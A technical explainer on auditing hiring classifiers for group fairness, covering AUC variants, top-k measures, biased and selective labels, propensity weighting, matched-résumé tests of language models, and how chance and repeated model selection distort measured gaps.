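They tested the measure on data about 6,167 defendants from the COMPAS dispute, using a simple model of their own and treating "did not reoffend" as the positive label. The AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so the model appeared to work slightly better for Black defendants. But when Black defendants who did not reoffend were compared with white defendants who did, the model ranked the Black defendants as safer only 60% of the time. When white defendants who did not reoffend were compared with Black defendants who did, it ranked the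 white defendants as safer 81% of the time. They found the same pattern, with smaller differences, when predicting which of 30,162 people had high incomes. Black people had a higher AUC than white people (0.92 against 0.90) but a lower cross-group AUC (0.87 against 0.94).

A cross-group gap doesn't always mean that the scores are wrong. Consider a classifier with only two scores, 0.6 and 0.2, and 100 applicants from each group:

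| Score | Group A: qualified | Group A: unqualified | Group B: qualified | Group B: unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 60 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 60% of people who score 0.6 and 20% of those who score 0.2 are qualified in each group. Yet the cross-group AUC is 0.80 for group A's qualified applicants and 0.58 for group B's. The base rates are 40% in group A and 30% in group B, so a larger share of group A gets the high score, among both qualified and unqualified applicants. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, calling a cross-group gap unfair relies on the moral assumption that qualified people in each group should face similar risks of losing out to someone unqualified. Calibration conflicts with equal cross-group AUCs here in much the same way as it conflicts with equalized odds. Different base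 rates can't explain the gap in the sixteen-person example, though, because half of each group is qualified.

A developer can easily remove the gap by rescaling one group's scores with a formula that preserves their order. When Kallus and Zhou did this with the COMPAS data, the two cross-group values were within a point of each other and the overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. But they doubt such adjustments are appropriate, and Title VII would stop a US employer from making one for race or sex. The developer would instead have to find the feature that causes the deduction and decide whether the job justifies using it.

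### Precision-recall AUC

Some evaluations also report a *precision-recall AUC*, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each qualified applicant's position in the ranking. In group A, the first three applicants are qualified, so precision is 1 at each of their positions. The fourth qualified applicant is sixth, where precision is 4/6. The average of these four values is 0.92.

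Precision-recall AUC depends heavily on the base rate. As Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, a random ranking has a precision-recall AUC equal to the base rate. For Model 1's applicants, that would be 0.40 in group A and 0.20 in group B, while the ordinary AUC would be 0.5 in both. The base rate also affects rankings that are better than random. If group A had four unqualified applicants instead of one at each of the scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its precision-recall AUC would fall from 0.92 to 0.83. An auditor comparing groups on this measure should therefore report the base rates too.

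Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall curves when qualified applicants are rare, because a low false positive rate can then be misleading. If 9,900 applicants are unqualified, a false positive rate of 5% means the classifier recommends 495 of them.

The advice is popular, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to choose the measure. They start from two formulas. In both, the developer sets the threshold at each qualified applicant's score in turn and averages the results:

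AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

precision-recall AUC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false positive rate / selection rate)

Near the top of the ranking the selection rate is small, so dividing by it makes mistakes there more costly. The ordinary AUC treats all misordered pairs alike. For example, take six applicants, three of them qualified (Q) and three unqualified (U), and swap two neighbors who are in the wrong order:

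| Ranking, best first | AUC | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|
| U Q Q U Q U | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Q U Q U Q U (first and second swapped) | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| U Q Q Q U U (fourth and fifth swapped) | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Both swaps raise the AUC equally, but the swap at the top raises the precision-recall AUC more than three times as much as the other swap. That extra weight on the top of the ranking suits an employer with one interview slot, but an employer who mainly wants to avoid missing qualified applicants would care more about those ranked near the bottom.

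Precision-recall AUC's emphasis on the top of the ranking can be unfair when base rates differ, since the group with more qualified people tends to hold more of the high scores. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. At each step they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways and kept the best version. Choosing by overall AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by overall precision-recall AUC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. In experiments on four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates and mostly followed this pattern where the difference was larger. Model 1's base rates differ only by a factor of two, so the effect might be small. Still, a developer who chooses among models by their overall precision-recall AUC should check that the choice doesn't worsen the ranking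 for the group with fewer qualified applicants.

### Why shortlists need top-*k* measures

A classifier can have a high AUC and still produce a useless shortlist. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are qualified. The classifier ranks 495 unqualified people first, then all 100 qualified ones, then everyone else. Each qualified applicant outranks 95% of the unqualified ones, so the AUC is 0.95. But if the employer interviews the top 100, none of them will be qualified.

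This case is extreme, but any measure that averages over the whole ranking includes comparisons that no recruiter will make. For a shortlist of *k* people, measuring only the top *k* is better. Recall at *k* is the share of qualified applicants who make the list, and *precision at k* is the share of people on the list who are qualified.

An auditor needs both precision and recall. Suppose the employer in the sixteen-person example interviews the top four applicants, who score 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7. All four are qualified, so precision at 4 is 100% for each group. Recall at 4 is 75% in group A and 25% in group B, a gap that an employer who looked only at the shortlist would miss.

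Two other measures come from research on search engines. The *mean reciprocal rank* scores each search by the position of the first suitable candidate, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, then averages over searches. It suits an employer who needs only one good candidate. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG, allows for degrees of suitability. A candidate with relevance *rel* in position *r* contributes

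(2^*rel* − 1) / log₂(*r* + 1)

If candidates are rated from 0 to 3, a candidate rated 3 (ideal) adds 7 points when ranked first but only 3.5 when ranked third. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, a paper by researchers at the French freelancing platform Malt, used these measures to compare 11 models that match profiles to project descriptions. Suitable profiles filled 85% of the top ten places with the best model and 61% with the weakest. The profiles were synthetic and a language model judged which were suitable, but its ratings agreed with three human raters' about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

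The researchers also made copies of 669 profiles that differed only in grammatical gender. When at least one version of a profile reached the top ten, they checked whether both did. In English, both always did. In French, both did 20% of the time for one model and never for another. Even the model with the best shortlists kept both versions in the top ten only 74% of the time in French and 53% in Spanish, although it had little overall tendency to favor either gender. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so a comparison of group averages could easily have missed that individual freelancers were losing places because of grammatical gender.

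### Group AUCs in real hiring data

Few studies report AUCs by group for real applicants. One that does is by Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, who obtained records of about 799,000 applications to 3,608 job postings at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict from the résumé and job description whether a human screener had passed the applicant, and another to predict whether a hiring manager then advanced them. They evaluated both on applications held back from training:

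| | AUC, women | AUC, men | Women in test set | Men in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening model | 0.83 | 0.83 | 31,364 | 42,393 |
| Hiring-manager model | 0.68 | 0.68 | 4,679 | 6,678 |

The screening model's AUC varied more between types of job than between women and men, from 0.78 in customer service to 0.86 in legal and public relations. On small test sets, an AUC gap can easily be due to chance, but with this many applicants, a large gap between women and men probably would have shown up. Parasurama and Ipeirotis also found little or no difference in error rates, which makes a hidden deduction like group B's unlikely.

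The labels are past human decisions, so an AUC of 0.83 measures how well the model imitates screeners, including any bias they had.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis argue that equal predictive accuracy isn't enough when a person makes the next decision. On average, 233 people applied for each job, about 36 passed the first screening and about 7 got past the first interview. Suppose the screening scores agree with the hiring managers' opinions more closely for men than for women. Shortlisted men will then tend to be people the managers like, while more of the shortlisted women will fail at the interview, even if the screening AUCs are equal. In this data, the average difference in agreement was close to zero, but for individual postings the correlation for men minus the correlation for women ranged from −0.4 to 0.2. Some of that spread is probably chance.

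A vendor's comparison shows how much an overall AUC can leave out. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg et al., 2025) compared nine large language models with Match Score, a matching model built by Eightfold.ai. All four authors work for Eightfold.ai, so they had a commercial interest in the result. They used about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, labelled positive if the candidate succeeded, for example by getting an on-site interview or an offer. Match Score had an AUC of 0.85, and the language models' AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.77.

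The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison was uneven because Eightfold.ai had trained Match Score on earlier hiring data, while the language models had only a prompt. If the recruiters who produced the labels could see Match Scores, the labels would also partly reflect those scores. The language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now several generations old.

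Match Score had a smaller lead on precision-recall AUC, scoring 0.83 against 0.80 for the best language model. Those figures are hard to interpret because Anzenberg and colleagues don't give the base rate, the share of candidates with positive labels. All nine language models had a higher precision-recall AUC than ordinary AUC, which suggests that the base rate was perhaps half or more. In the technology companies' data, only about 15% of applicants passed the first screening. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how well any of these systems would pick a shortlist from an ordinary pool.

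Anzenberg and colleagues measure fairness only with impact ratios, using the median score as the threshold. The lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.96 for Match Score and between 0.64 and 0.81 for the language models. They conclude that a well-designed model can be both accurate and fair. But the accuracy figures are for all applicants together, and impact ratios don't account for who was qualified, so Match Score could have achieved both results while ranking the members of one group badly. The data included labels and self-reported race and gender, so computing the AUC for each group would have taken little extra work.

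### When a system can't tell applicants apart

A classifier that gives everyone the same score can't rank applicants, but it has an AUC of 0.5 in every group, so all its AUC gaps are zero. Its cross-group AUCs are also equal, and its impact ratio is 1.

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Kevin Webster asked 13 versions of free chatbots from mid-2025 to rate fictitious résumés from 1 to 100, changing only the applicant's name. The fast version of Grok appeared almost perfectly neutral. For a finance job and a human resources job, its average ratings were the same for Black, Hispanic and white names of both sexes as for résumés with no name. Its ratings differed slightly by name only for an underqualified applicant for a fraud prevention job.

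Webster then submitted each résumé for the other two jobs as well. These are the average ratings for the human resources job:

| Résumé | Grok (fast) | ChatGPT (fast) |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources manager | 92 | 83 |
| Team manager in banking, with a graphic design degree | 92 | 61 |
| Senior finance manager | 89 | 24 |

Across all three jobs, whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings and none of the variation in Grok's. Grok could recognise some unsuitable applicants, and rated a polished service-industry résumé only 15 for the finance job. But when Webster submitted a service-industry résumé stuffed with nonsensical mentions of finance terms, such as overhearing conversations about working capital, Grok rated it 92. ChatGPT gave both résumés low ratings.

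The test used very few résumés, and the chatbots have changed since, so it doesn't show how Grok or ChatGPT would do today. The problem it exposed applies to any audit that reports only gaps. A vendor should have to publish each group's AUC as well as the gap, since 0.52 and 0.52 is a much worse result than 0.85 and 0.83. If there are no labels, an auditor can do what Webster did and submit some résumés that plainly don't fit the job.

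## The labels, and the applicants whose outcomes are never seen

Accuracy, recall, precision and AUC all compare a classifier's output with a label, so an error in the label becomes an error in the metric. The label may be wrong because the people who produced it were biased, or missing because the employer never hired the applicant. Either problem can hide a large gap between groups.

### When the label repeats past discrimination

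Model 1's applicant pool includes 500 people from group B, and the records label 100 of them as qualified. Suppose the label is "was hired", and 150 of the 500 could have done the job, but past managers hired 100 of those 150 and turned away the other 50 because of their group. The records then count those 50 as unqualified.

A classifier trained on these records might learn to repeat the managers' decisions exactly. The table compares it with a classifier that recommends all 150 able people:

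| Group B | Repeats the managers' decisions | Recommends everyone able |
|---|---|---|
| People recommended | 100 | 150 |
| Recall, using the labels | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, using the labels | 0% | 12.5% |
| Precision, using the labels | 100% | 67% |
| Accuracy, using the labels | 100% | 90% |
| Share of able people recommended | 67% | 100% |

The biased classifier has perfect recall even though it rejects a third of the able people in group B. If group A's labels are correct and neither classifier makes mistakes there, an auditor would find no gap between the groups in any of the biased classifier's error rates. The better classifier would appear less accurate and less precise for group B, so a developer choosing by validation results would discard it. A test set wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its labels come from the same managers.

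The impact ratio does differ, at 0.50 for the biased classifier and 0.75 for the better one. But a perfect classifier would also get 0.50 if the labels were right, so the auditor can't tell from the ratio whether to trust the labels.

### Does a performance rating solve the problem?

An employer could train the classifier on how well people did in the job instead of whether they were hired. That label is closer to ability, but a manager who is prejudiced against a group may also rate its members too low.

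If the ratings are fair, changing the label can even reverse the bias. Suppose that in both groups, equal numbers of applicants with a certain CV have a 40%, 60% and 80% chance of performing well. The manager can tell them apart at the interview but doesn't record how. From group A the manager hires everyone with at least a 60% chance, and from group B only those with an 80% chance. The group A hires then succeed 70% of the time and the group B hires 80% of the time, which is the pattern the outcome test is designed to detect. A classifier that learns from these hires, and can tell the groups apart, will predict 70% for any group A applicant with this CV and 80% for any group B applicant, although the true average is 60% in both groups.

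Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a general version of this result, in which the more biased the manager is against a group, the more the classifier favors that group. They also show that the classifier inherits the manager's bias instead if the developer trains it to predict the manager's decisions, or treats everyone the manager rejected as a failure. So two developers with the same records can build classifiers with opposite biases.

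An employer can't count on the reversal, because the proof requires unbiased performance labels, a manager who holds one group to a higher bar out of prejudice, and useful information that the manager has and the classifier lacks. Rambachan and Roth illustrate the reversal with simulations based on police stops in New York, not with hiring data.

### Why recall among employees isn't recall among applicants

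Performance labels exist only for people the employer hired. Researchers call these *selective labels*, because an earlier decision determines who gets one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court only learns whether a defendant fails to return if the judge releases them.

Suppose an employer hired 50 of last year's 500 applicants from group B, and 30 of them did well. It now tries a new classifier on all 500. The classifier recommends 24 of those 30, so its recall among the people hired is 80%. But perhaps 70 of the 450 rejected applicants would also have done well, and the classifier recommends only 14 of them. Its recall among all applicants would then be 38 of 100, or 38%. The employer can't calculate this figure, because it doesn't know which rejected applicants would have done well.

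The same difficulty affects accuracy, AUC and the false positive rate, and it affects precision unless the employer hires everyone the classifier recommends. Selection rates need no labels, which is why *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves them out of its analysis. The paper calls it naive to compute a gap only among accepted people. As an alternative, it studies training a second model to predict the missing labels, but errors in those predictions distort the gap.

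Results from employees may still carry over to applicants under some conditions, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, explain. If recruiters chose people using only information that the classifier also has, the best possible classifier's scores would mean the same for applicants as for employees. If recruiters also picked up on real ability in ways the classifier can't, the scores may mean something different. Even in the favorable case, recall can change, because employees and applicants are different mixtures of people. (Moving from one to the other is a kind of distribution shift.)

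### Range restriction

Personnel psychologists have dealt with missing outcomes since at least the 1940s. An employer that hires mostly high scorers ends up with employees whose scores are similar, so the scores seem to predict performance less well than they would among all applicants. Psychologists call this *range restriction*.

Robert Thorndike, who later proposed one of the rival definitions of a fair test, described several corrections. The best known applies when the employer selected people directly on the score:

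corrected correlation = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between score and performance among employees, and *u* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. If *r* is 0.30 and *u* is 2, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √1.27, or about 0.53.

The formula assumes that score and performance have the same straight-line relationship, with the same scatter around it, among people the employer hired and people it didn't. In *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues in Amazon's hiring research group simulated a case where this is false. Most of their simulated candidates were poorly qualified, and the score did not predict performance for that group. Few of them became employees, so the correlation among employees was higher than the correlation among all candidates,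 by 0.13 on average with 10,000 candidates. The standard correction increased this error to 0.15.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Bakhos and colleagues recommend *inverse propensity weighting*, which doesn't assume a straight line. The auditor estimates each employee's *propensity*, the chance that the employer would hire someone with that employee's record, and weights the employee by one divided by that chance. An employee with a 5% propensity then stands for 20 applicants.

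Consider group B again, with two kinds of applicant:

| | Conventional career | Unconventional career |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 400 |
| Hired | 50 (50%) | 20 (5%) |
| Weight | 2 | 20 |
| Hired and performed well | 30 | 4 |
| Of these, recommended by the classifier | 27 | 1 |

Among employees, the classifier's recall is 28 out of 34, or 82%. With the weights, it is

(27 × 2 + 1 × 20) / (30 × 2 + 4 × 20) = 74 / 140 = 53%

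The weighted figure is lower because the classifier is bad at recognising good people with unconventional careers, who are rare among employees but common among applicants. The figure is also unstable, since it would be 67% if the classifier had recommended two of the four instead of one.

Large weights are a serious practical problem. In the same simulation, the simplest version of the method underestimated the correlation by 0.10, while a version that capped the largest weights and rescaled the rest came within 0.01. The rescaling cancels out when calculating recall, but the cap still helps keep one person from dominating the result.

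Weighting also depends on *overlap*, which means every kind of applicant must have had some chance of being hired. If the employer never hired anyone without a degree, no employee can be weighted to represent those applicants, and the auditor can estimate recall only for applicants with degrees.

The remaining assumption is that recruiters didn't rely on anything missing from the records. Suppose the 20 people with unconventional careers were hired because of strong references that nobody saved. They would be a poor guide to the 380 whom the employer rejected, and the weights would multiply the error.

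### Comparing lenient and strict recruiters

Some employers assign applications to recruiters more or less at random, which lets auditors test for hidden information. Suppose two recruiters each receive 1,000 applications. The strict one interviews 50 people, and the employer hires 10 of them. The lenient one interviews 100 people, and the employer hires 15. If the lenient recruiter would have interviewed everyone the strict one did, the extra 50 interviews led to 5 extra hires. So 10% of these borderline applicants were hired, compared with 20% of those the strict recruiter would also interview.

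A drop like this indicates that recruiters can recognise stronger applicants. If it persists among applicants with similar records, the recruiters are probably using something that isn't in the data, and inverse propensity weighting will overestimate how well the rejected applicants would have done. If the success rate doesn't fall, the weighting is easier to trust.

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same differences to compare a model with human decision-makers, through a method called *contraction*. In hiring, the auditor would start with everyone the most lenient recruiter accepted, whose outcomes are known. The auditor would then remove the people the classifier scored lowest until the number left matched the number a stricter recruiter accepted. The auditor could compare the outcomes of those left with the outcomes of the stricter recruiter's choices without having to guess any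 of them.

An auditor has to extrapolate to estimate error gaps for everyone, including people whom no decision-maker accepted. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did this for bail in New York City in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020). The more defendants a judge releases, the closer the misconduct rate among those released gets to the rate among all defendants. By extending this trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, they estimated the base rate of misconduct in each group. They found that an algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Their *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025) used the same approach to build algorithms that removed this disparity and predicted more accurately.

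Hiring is a harder case because recruiters reject most applicants. Judges release most defendants, so the imaginary judge isn't so different from a real lenient one. In hiring, an auditor would have to extend the trend much further, and a small mistake in its slope could change the answer considerably.

### What *Hiring as Exploration* found

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) applied two methods, weighting and comparing recruiters, to data on real applicants. The data covered 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large US company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés. A positive label meant that the company would hire the applicant after an interview, so applicants who weren't interviewed had no label.

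They trained two models on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then had each model choose from the later applicants, taking as many people as the recruiters had interviewed. The *supervised* model picked people with the highest predicted chance of being hired, as commercial tools generally do. The *exploring* model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty about the prediction

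The bonus is larger for people whose backgrounds are rare in the training data. Interviewing some of them lets the company check whether its low opinion of such backgrounds is justified.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of people selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of people selected whom the company would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

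About 13% of the later applicants were Black or Hispanic. The bottom row is a form of precision, and the models' figures in it are estimates from inverse propensity weighting. An auditor who saw only that row would consider the two models similar and slightly prefer the supervised one, although it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

Li and colleagues checked the assumptions behind the weighting. Every applicant the models selected had some estimated chance of being chosen for an interview by the recruiters. Applicants were randomly assigned to recruiters, and those chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones. Hidden information is therefore unlikely to explain the models' advantage.

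Results for applicants the company interviewed, which need no weighting, point the same way. Among them, the company hired 17% to 19% of those favored only by the supervised model, compared with 5% to 7% of those favored only by a model that imitated the recruiters.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter, the company hired about 8.5% of those with high exploring scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. Given the published margins of error, that difference could easily be due to chance. The models probably chose better than the recruiters, but the tripling in the table depends heavily on the weighting.

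The label is also the company's own hiring decision, which may be biased. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their results as a test of whether a model can improve decisions by the company's own standards. They had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period, too few to train a model. The exploring model used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which would be legally risky for a US employer. Without those inputs, 14% of the people it selected were Black or Hispanic, still more than the recruiters' share.

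A simpler kind of exploration would help auditors even more. If the employer interviewed a small random sample of the people its classifier rejected, every applicant would have a known chance of an interview, and the auditor could compute the weights exactly. The sample would still have to be fairly large, because if 2% of rejected applicants are qualified, the employer would find only about two of them in 100 extra interviews.

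### Matched applications

An auditor can avoid outcome labels by using pairs of matched applications, which differ only in a signal of group membership such as the name. The applicants in each pair are equally qualified by any reasonable definition, so if one group does better over many pairs, the signal must be the cause.

Economists developed the method to test human employers. In the best-known study, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

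*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 language models for racial as well as gender bias, using 24,024 pairs of profiles for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of white candidates. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favored Black candidates, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

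The gap between groups can be small even when many paired candidates get different answers. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15% of the total), but most of these differences cancelled out.

When a new name changes a résumé's ranking, the reason may have little to do with race or gender. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested four models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job advert. When they gave a top-five résumé a name associated with another race or gender, it fell out of the top five 46% of the time on average. But a few typing errors, or another name from the same group, sometimes affected the rankings about as much. An auditor should therefore test these changes too, and treat only the additional effect of changing the group as evidence of bias.

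A bias between equally good candidates may also shrink when one candidate is clearly better. Castleman and colleagues tested models on résumés of known quality. When the résumés stated race and gender, the models wrongly preferred white men over equally qualified candidates 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for other groups. When one candidate was clearly better, the models' errors favored the groups at similar rates. A bias that mostly affects choices between equally good candidates will matter more to an employer with many similar applicants than to one with a few clear favorites.

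### Using matched applications to check the labels

Matched applications can also show how much biased labels distort an audit. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which economists sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 US job openings. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the résumés were comparable, the callback rates should have been equal, so the difference measures the bias in the label "got a callback".

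Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to predict callbacks and had each one recommend the top 16% of applicants. They also tried a common remedy, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Finally, they repaired the labels. They estimated how much each applicant's chance of a callback depended on age, then removed callbacks from the younger applicants who had benefited most and gave callbacks to the older applicants who had lost most, until the rates matched.

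The table shows the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, using a standard type of model called a random forest:

| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Equalized by deletion | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equalized by deletion | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

The remedy seemed to have overcorrected with the original labels, producing a classifier that favored older applicants, but with the repaired labels the same classifier still favored younger ones. For a neural network, the gap after the remedy was 9.5 points with the repaired labels.

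The direction of the error is more credible than its size. Nobody knows which of these invented applicants deserved a callback, so the gaps depend on how the researchers chose which labels to change. The classifiers were also poor, with AUCs of about 0.58 and 0.59 on the original data. But the experiment shows that biased labels can reverse the apparent direction of a gap, and an auditor with ordinary hiring records could not detect the reversal.

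### What matched tests miss

Matched tests detect a classifier's response to the signal that the auditor changes, such as a name, but not to the *proxies* (other features associated with the group) that stay the same. For example, a classifier that penalizes career breaks will treat "Emily" and "Greg" identically if both résumés have the same break, yet it may still reject far more women, because more women take career breaks.

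An auditor can change the proxies too. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) resets a list of protected attributes and proxies to the values of the advantaged group, scores the applicant again and flags any decision that changes. This method can detect only the proxies on the list. In Barach's tests on public data about incomes and criminal defendants, correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but didn't make selection rates equal. Features that Barach had classed as merit, such as education and working hours, also differed between groups, and someone still has to decide which of them the job justifies.

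Matched tests can also miss a classifier that works less well for one group's real applicants. Suppose a classifier ignores names and selects 90% of qualified people with conventional careers but 50% of those with unconventional ones. If 80% of group A's qualified applicants have conventional careers but only 40% of group B's do, recall is 82% in group A and 66% in group B. A name-swap test would show no difference, because both members of each pair have the same career. The auditor can discover the 16-point gap only with outcomes for real applicants from both groups, including some with unconventional careers whom the employer would normally have rejected.

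## Chance and repeated model selection

Even if every applicant's label is correct, a validation set and a test set drawn from the same population will usually give different gaps, because each contains a limited number of people and chance determines who they are. If the developer used the validation set to choose among models, the chosen model will tend to look fairer on that set than it is.

### How far a gap can be off by chance

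Every metric in the Model 1 table is a share of some number of people. The *standard error* of a share is roughly how far it typically falls from its true value because of who happened to be in the sample. For a share *p* calculated from *n* people, it is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the metric's denominator. Model 1's accuracy of 84% in group B uses all 500 applicants, so its standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 500), or 1.6 percentage points. Its recall of 60% uses only the 100 qualified applicants, so the standard error is 4.9 points.

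The standard error of a gap combines the standard errors of the two groups. Recall in group A has a standard error of 2.0 points, so the standard error of the recall gap is √(4.9² + 2.0²) = 5.3 points. A *95% interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If a developer drew many samples and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. For Model 1's recall gap, the interval is about 10 to 30 points.

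| Metric | People counted, A | People counted, B | Gap (A minus B) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 1,000 | 500 | 24 points | 2.4 | 19 to 29 |
| Accuracy | 1,000 | 500 | −4 points | 2.1 | −8 to 0 |
| Recall | 400 | 100 | 20 points | 5.3 | 10 to 30 |
| False positive rate | 600 | 400 | 10 points | 2.2 | 6 to 14 |
| Precision | 440 | 100 | 13 points | 5.3 | 2 to 23 |

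The recall gap is much more informative about wrongful rejections than the accuracy gap, but its standard error is two and a half times as large. Model 1's recall gap is wide enough that its interval still excludes zero. If group B had only 20 qualified applicants and Model 1 correctly classified 12 of them, recall would still be 60%, but the interval for the gap would run from −2 to 42 points and include zero.

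Adding data reduces uncertainty slowly, because halving a standard error requires four times as many people. To narrow the interval for the recall gap to plus or minus 5 percentage points without adding anyone to group A, the developer would need about 960 qualified people from group B. At a base rate of 20%, that means about 4,800 group B applicants.

Chance alone can therefore make validation and test results disagree a lot. If both sets are the size of the one in the example, the difference between their recall gaps has a standard error of 7.5 points. Model 1 could show a gap of 13 points on one set and 27 on the other without anything having changed.

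In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies of hiring tools surveyed by Fabris and colleagues. They found that 21 of 28 sets of results (75%) included no measure of variability, so readers have to guess how much those results might vary by chance.

A narrow interval can mislead too, if it describes an average over many vacancies. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified candidates with white and Black men's names for thousands of combinations of job and résumé. The impact ratio averaged 0.763, with a 95% interval of 0.759 to 0.768, but in single screenings it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 and fell below 0.8 in 55% of them. For an employer with one vacancy, that spread matters more than the average. Some of the spread is chance, since each screening selected only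 50 people. The ratio would also fall below 0.8 quite often for a model that reacted to individual names but favored neither race.

### Picking the best-looking of many models

Now suppose a developer trains 20 models, all with a true recall gap of 20 points, and measures each on a validation set like the one in the example. The measured gaps will scatter around 20 points with a standard error of 5.3. If the 20 estimates are independent, the lowest will be about 1.87 standard errors below the true value on average, so the best-looking model will show a gap of

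20 − 1.87 × 5.3 ≈ 10 points

The developer chooses that model, and on the test set the gap is about 20 points again. All 20 models were equally unfair, and this one had the smallest validation gap by chance, so the larger gap on the test set doesn't mean that the test is faulty or that the model has deteriorated.

The effect grows with the number of models and with the standard error:

| Models compared | Gap shown by the best-looking model, 100 qualified people in B | The same, 20 qualified people in B |
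|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 14 points | 7 points |
| 20 | 10 points | −1 point |
| 100 | 7 points | −8 points |

With 20 qualified people in group B, choosing among 20 models would be enough to make the gap seem to disappear. With 100 models, the selected model would appear to favor group B.

These figures exaggerate the problem, because the estimates aren't independent in practice. The developer measures every model on the same applicants, and similar models make mostly the same mistakes. If two models each have a recall of 60% in group B and agree on 90 of its 100 qualified applicants, the correlation between their recall estimates is about 0.8. When all the gap estimates have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the best-looking of 20 models shows on average

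20 − 1.87 × 5.3 × √(1 − *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5 that is 13 points, and with 0.8 it is about 16. So a developer comparing 20 slight variations of one model has much less to worry about than one comparing 20 very different models. But correlation doesn't make any single estimate more accurate. If the qualified group B members in the validation set happen to be unusually easy to recognise, all 20 models will look fairer than they are.

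The example also assumes that the models are equally unfair, and real ones won't be. Suppose their true gaps average 20 points with a standard deviation of 5.3, the same as the standard error, and the errors are independent. Of 20 models, the one with the smallest measured gap would then measure about 6 points and have a true gap of about 13. Searching for a fairer model, as Raghavan and Kim recommend, would have been worthwhile, because it reduced the true gap by about 7 points. But a vendor who quoted the 6 points to clients would be claiming a reduction of 14 points, twice the real one.

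Selecting for accuracy does less damage. Model 1's overall accuracy has a standard error of only 1 point, because it is calculated from all 1,500 people, so the best of 20 equally accurate models would look about 2 points too accurate at most. Choosing by accuracy also introduces little bias into the recall gap, which may then turn out either larger or smaller on the test set. A gap that has grown is what one would expect from a developer who selected for small gaps. (Trying many thresholds counts as selection too, although neighboring thresholds give highly correlated results.)

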